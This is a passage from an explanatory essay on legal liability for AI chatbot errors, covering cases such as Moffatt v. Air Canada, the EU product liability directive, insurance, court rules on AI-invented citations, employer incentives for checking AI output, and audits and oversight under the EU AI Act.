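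The number of days allowed for filing may be the same for every tenant in the state, but the tenant's deadline also depends on when and how the notice arrived. A court could publish the rule and a calculator it had tested. The tenant would still have to enter the right facts, and would need other help to find out whether the notice was valid.

### Making the party that can prevent the error pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That party will then compare the cost of prevention with the full damage instead of a small part of it.

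In the housing charity example, the risk of giving a wrong deadline carried an expected loss of $2.50 for the charity and $200 for the tenant. If the charity had to compensate tenants, its expected loss without a check would be $202.50. A $30 check that caught 98% of the errors would reduce this to about $34, including the check itself and compensation for the remaining errors, so the charity would check.

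This is *strict liability*, under which the charity pays for every error. Under a *negligence* rule, it would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. It would still have reason to make the $30 check, but tenants would bear the remaining $4 of expected damage. Either rule could be a mistake if the user can avoid the error more easily than the charity can. For instance, only the tenant knows when the notice arrived, so the charity can't easily prevent an error caused by the tenant typing the wrong date.

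*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, was partly about who should have checked a chatbot's answer. The chatbot, on the airline's website, told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the site gave the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have found the right information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

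The decision fits Calabresi's principle, since the airline could correct its chatbot once, while every passenger would otherwise have to check its answers separately. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statements about its own policy, whereas a general chatbot answers questions about other organizations' policies.

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement, but the journalist soon established that this was untrue and didn't publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because, given its warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or damage to himself. A general warning can thus protect a seller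 from liability even if it does little to help users find errors.

Later that year, a court in Hamburg temporarily barred Elon Musk's company xAI from spreading, through its chatbot Grok, a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Campact and Walters had not asked the chatbots anything, and outsiders like them can't protect themselves by checking answers they never see. In such cases, only the seller or the user who repeats the claim can check it in advance.

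### What the EU's new liability rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They also cover products that businesses supply for free, such as free chatbots.

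Under the directive, software is a product but information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not. It is unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer would count as a defect in the software or as information. Even if a court treated it as a defect, the directive would cover only some kinds of damage.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a user, who then loses income | Yes |
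| Wrong repair instructions damage a user's private car | Yes |
| An AI agent destroys personal photos that have no backup | Yes |
| An AI agent destroys files that the user also needs for work | No |
| A wrong deadline costs a tenant $4,000 | No |

The tenant's loss is a *pure economic loss*, meaning it doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. The directive leaves such losses to other laws, including national rules on contracts and negligence. So it could help someone who followed bad medical advice, but not someone who missed a benefits payment because of a chatbot's mistake.

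Financial losses may become more common as AI agents handle payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase said in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. The article also notes that a company can't use a contract term to escape its liability to a victim under the directive. That rule doesn't protect the bank's customers if they lose only money.

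EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. He also notes that the new rules abolish a €500 deductible for property damage. This should help people with small losses, although many may still find a claim more effort than it is worth.

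The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and allows authorities to fine them. A fine can encourage a company to prevent errors, but it doesn't compensate the person who acted on one.

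### When insurers or services withdraw

Liability encourages checking only if the company has something to lose. Suppose a small firm with $50,000 in assets gives 100 tenants a wrong deadline and owes each of them $4,000, or $400,000 in total. Its owners can lose only the $50,000, so most of the tenants' losses will go unpaid. Insurance would let the firm compensate all of them.

Insurance can also weaken the firm's reason to check, because the insurer pays for the errors. The insurer can respond by charging less for tested systems, requiring records of checks or auditing a sample of answers. It then does some of the monitoring that individual tenants can't afford. This works only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one, which is difficult when errors are rare.

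Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover. But in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. To sell such a policy, an insurer needs a measure of how the tool should perform, so someone has to test it.

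The strongest objection to liability is that it may raise prices or close services that poorer people rely on. The Bundesrat's comment on Germany's product liability bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. A large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. But in the example above, the expected cost to a charity with 5,000 tenants a year would rise from $12,500 to about $170,000, and the charity might close its chatbot.

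Without liability, an unchecked answer was worth an average of $180 to a tenant. With liability, the service is worth $380 if the charity checks its answers and compensates tenants for the remaining errors, and nothing if the charity closes. Tenants as a group therefore gain if at least 47% of them keep access to the service. That threshold rises to 76% if they would otherwise have checked the answer on the court's website, which raised the answer's value to $290.

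A government could reduce this risk by paying for the charity's checks, or by protecting charities from claims over answers that a public body has already checked. Taxpayers would then bear some of the cost. Protecting charities without requiring any checks would keep the services open but put the whole loss back on the tenants.

### What a duty to check does to someone who cannot

In US federal courts, anyone who signs a court document, whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant, already confirms that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. Some judges added rules specifically about AI after news broke in 2023 that lawyers in New York had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Those lawyers later had to pay $5,000. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft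 their filings or that a person had checked the result against print law reports or traditional legal databases.

A lawyer with a subscription to a legal database could comply easily. A self-represented litigant without one might have to go to a law library, so under the same rule c is higher for the person with fewer resources. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a similar rule for both lawyers and self-represented litigants but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

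Penalties raise the damage D that a filer suffers from an unchecked mistake. This can improve the behavior of filers who are able to check, but it doesn't enable others to check. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of winning $6,000, and preparing it with AI takes $300 worth of effort. Without a check, the court has a 30% chance of finding an invented citation and imposing a fine. One litigant can remove that risk by spending $100 worth of time checking, while another has no way to check.

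| Fine | Litigant who can check | Litigant who cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files unchecked, gains $900 | Files unchecked, gains $900 |
| $1,000 | Checks and files, gains $800 | Files unchecked, gains $600 |
| $4,000 | Checks and files, gains $800 | Gives up |

The gains are averages. Raising the fine from $1,000 to $4,000 doesn't make the first litigant more careful, but it keeps the second out of court. Courts could therefore use small fines or warnings for people who had no practical way to check, and reserve severe penalties for lawyers and people who repeat the mistake. The deterrence condition for audits similarly assumes that the employee could do the work properly.

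If courts are lenient towards self-represented litigants who cite invented cases, opponents and judges will spend time looking for those cases. A court could reduce this burden by automatically checking that every cited case exists when it receives a document. The court would pay for the system, and self-represented litigants would learn about invented cases before a judge saw them. The check wouldn't show whether a real case supported the argument.

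A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, would make chatbot owners liable if their chatbots gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, may legally give. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect owners from liability.

Owners could respond by paying lawyers to check the answers or by making their chatbots refuse legal questions. Refusing would usually be cheaper. In the earlier example, refusal would raise the expected loss of a tenant who relied on the chatbot from $400 to $1,200. A tenant who could afford a lawyer would lose much less.

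The bill would do more good if chatbots were wrong more often than people acting without advice, or if users greatly overestimated how reliable the answers were. It might also encourage companies to offer services in which professionals check the answers. It is uncertain whether those services would reach people who can't pay for a lawyer, and a law that only removed unchecked answers would leave these people with the same legal problem and less help.

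### What employers can change

An employer has more options than a court, because it can train workers, choose the AI system and decide what to reward. Huang and colleagues test these options in their model of workers who choose whether to do a task by hand, trust an AI system's output or check it.

Huang and colleagues first look for the cheapest training that would bring a worker up to the employer's standard, a payoff of 6.4. Their formulas imply that a slow worker with little checking skill (β = 0.2, α = 0.1) needs either 0.30 more checking skill or 0.52 more efficiency by hand. If a unit of each costs the same, as they assume, teaching checking is cheaper. They find that this is usually so.

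A fast worker with equally poor checking skill (β = 0.7, α = 0.1) is one exception. This worker would need 0.18 more checking skill, but only slightly more than 0.02 more efficiency, at which point the worker prefers to do the task by hand. In reality, a course in checking might cost much more or less than practice at the task.

The next table applies the formulas to the other three options. Huang and colleagues consider raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 70%, paying the worker a bonus of 1 for each task done right, and paying the worker 0.2 per unit of checking effort. The last three columns show how much the employer gains or loses per task after paying any bonus or reward.

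| Worker | Employer's payoff at the start | Better AI | Bonus for results | Reward for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, α = 0.1 (trusts AI) | 4.90 | +1.30 | −0.65 | 0 |
| β = 0.5, α = 0.3 (checks AI) | 6.25 | +0.79 | −0.53 | +0.31 |
| β = 0.5, α = 1.0 (checks AI) | 8.48 | +0.59 | −0.70 | +0.09 |
| β = 0.71, α = 0.1 (trusts AI) | 4.90 | +1.30 | +1.42 | 0 |
| β = 0.8, α = 0.1 (works by hand) | 7.20 | −1.00 | −0.75 | 0 |
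| β = 0.8, α = 0.3 (works by hand) | 7.20 | +0.20 | −0.75 | −0.32 |

Better AI helps five of these six employers. It doesn't help the sixth, whose worker used to do good work by hand and now trusts the AI without checking.

The employer loses money on the bonus for results with every worker except the one with β = 0.71. That worker was close to preferring manual work, and the bonus is just large enough to change the decision. The employer pays the others mostly for work they would have done right anyway. Huang and colleagues get better results when the employer chooses a different bonus for each worker. But in that version they also assume that a bonus brings the employer an additional benefit that grows with the square of the bonus, so part of the improvement comes from that assumption.

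Rewarding visible checking works best for workers with moderate skill. With the reward, the worker with α = 0.3 increases their effort from 0.49 to 0.75 and catches 31% of the AI's errors instead of 23%. The reward has no effect on workers who are too unskilled to find checking worthwhile. The last worker in the table switches from working by hand to using AI and checking it carefully, which leaves the employer slightly worse off.

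An employer would have to observe real effort to use such a reward. Software can record how long a document stays open, but a worker can leave it open while doing something else. The employer could instead insert known errors into some drafts and pay for those the worker catches, provided that someone removes the rest before the drafts go out. This would measure η more directly, but someone would have to prepare the errors. If the employer punished missed errors without allowing time to look for them, workers could be penalized for a workload they didn't choose.

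### Why an audit of the company isn't a check of the answer

AI companies have also agreed to outside audits. On September 29, 2026, they signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

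An auditor of internal controls examines whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. Suppose the auditor confirms that a company tests its chatbot every month and investigates serious complaints. The auditor has not checked the chatbot's answer to the tenant, which may still have a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would still cost $4,000. Checking the answer on the court's website is therefore as worthwhile as before.

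Audits can reduce ε if they lead a company to test its models better. They would help users more directly if auditors measured and published error rates for legal, medical and financial questions, broken down by language. Users could then compare εD with the cost of a check. The company would pay for the tests at first and might pass the cost on to customers, but the number of tests needn't rise with the number of users. A published average could still mislead someone whose question was unusually difficult.

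The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. Many systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit count as high-risk. The person harmed by a mistake in such a decision often never uses the AI system and has no chance to check its output.

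The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products start in August 2028. The oversight duties themselves have not changed. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026, so they at least know that an answer may need an AI-specific check.

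Assigning someone to oversee a system doesn't ensure that they check its output. Suppose a benefits office gives one employee 240 AI-assisted decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The employee can check only 48 of them, or 20%, so the office would need five employees to check them all. If it can't afford them, it could check all the refusals first, because a wrongly refused applicant may have no money to live on while they appeal.
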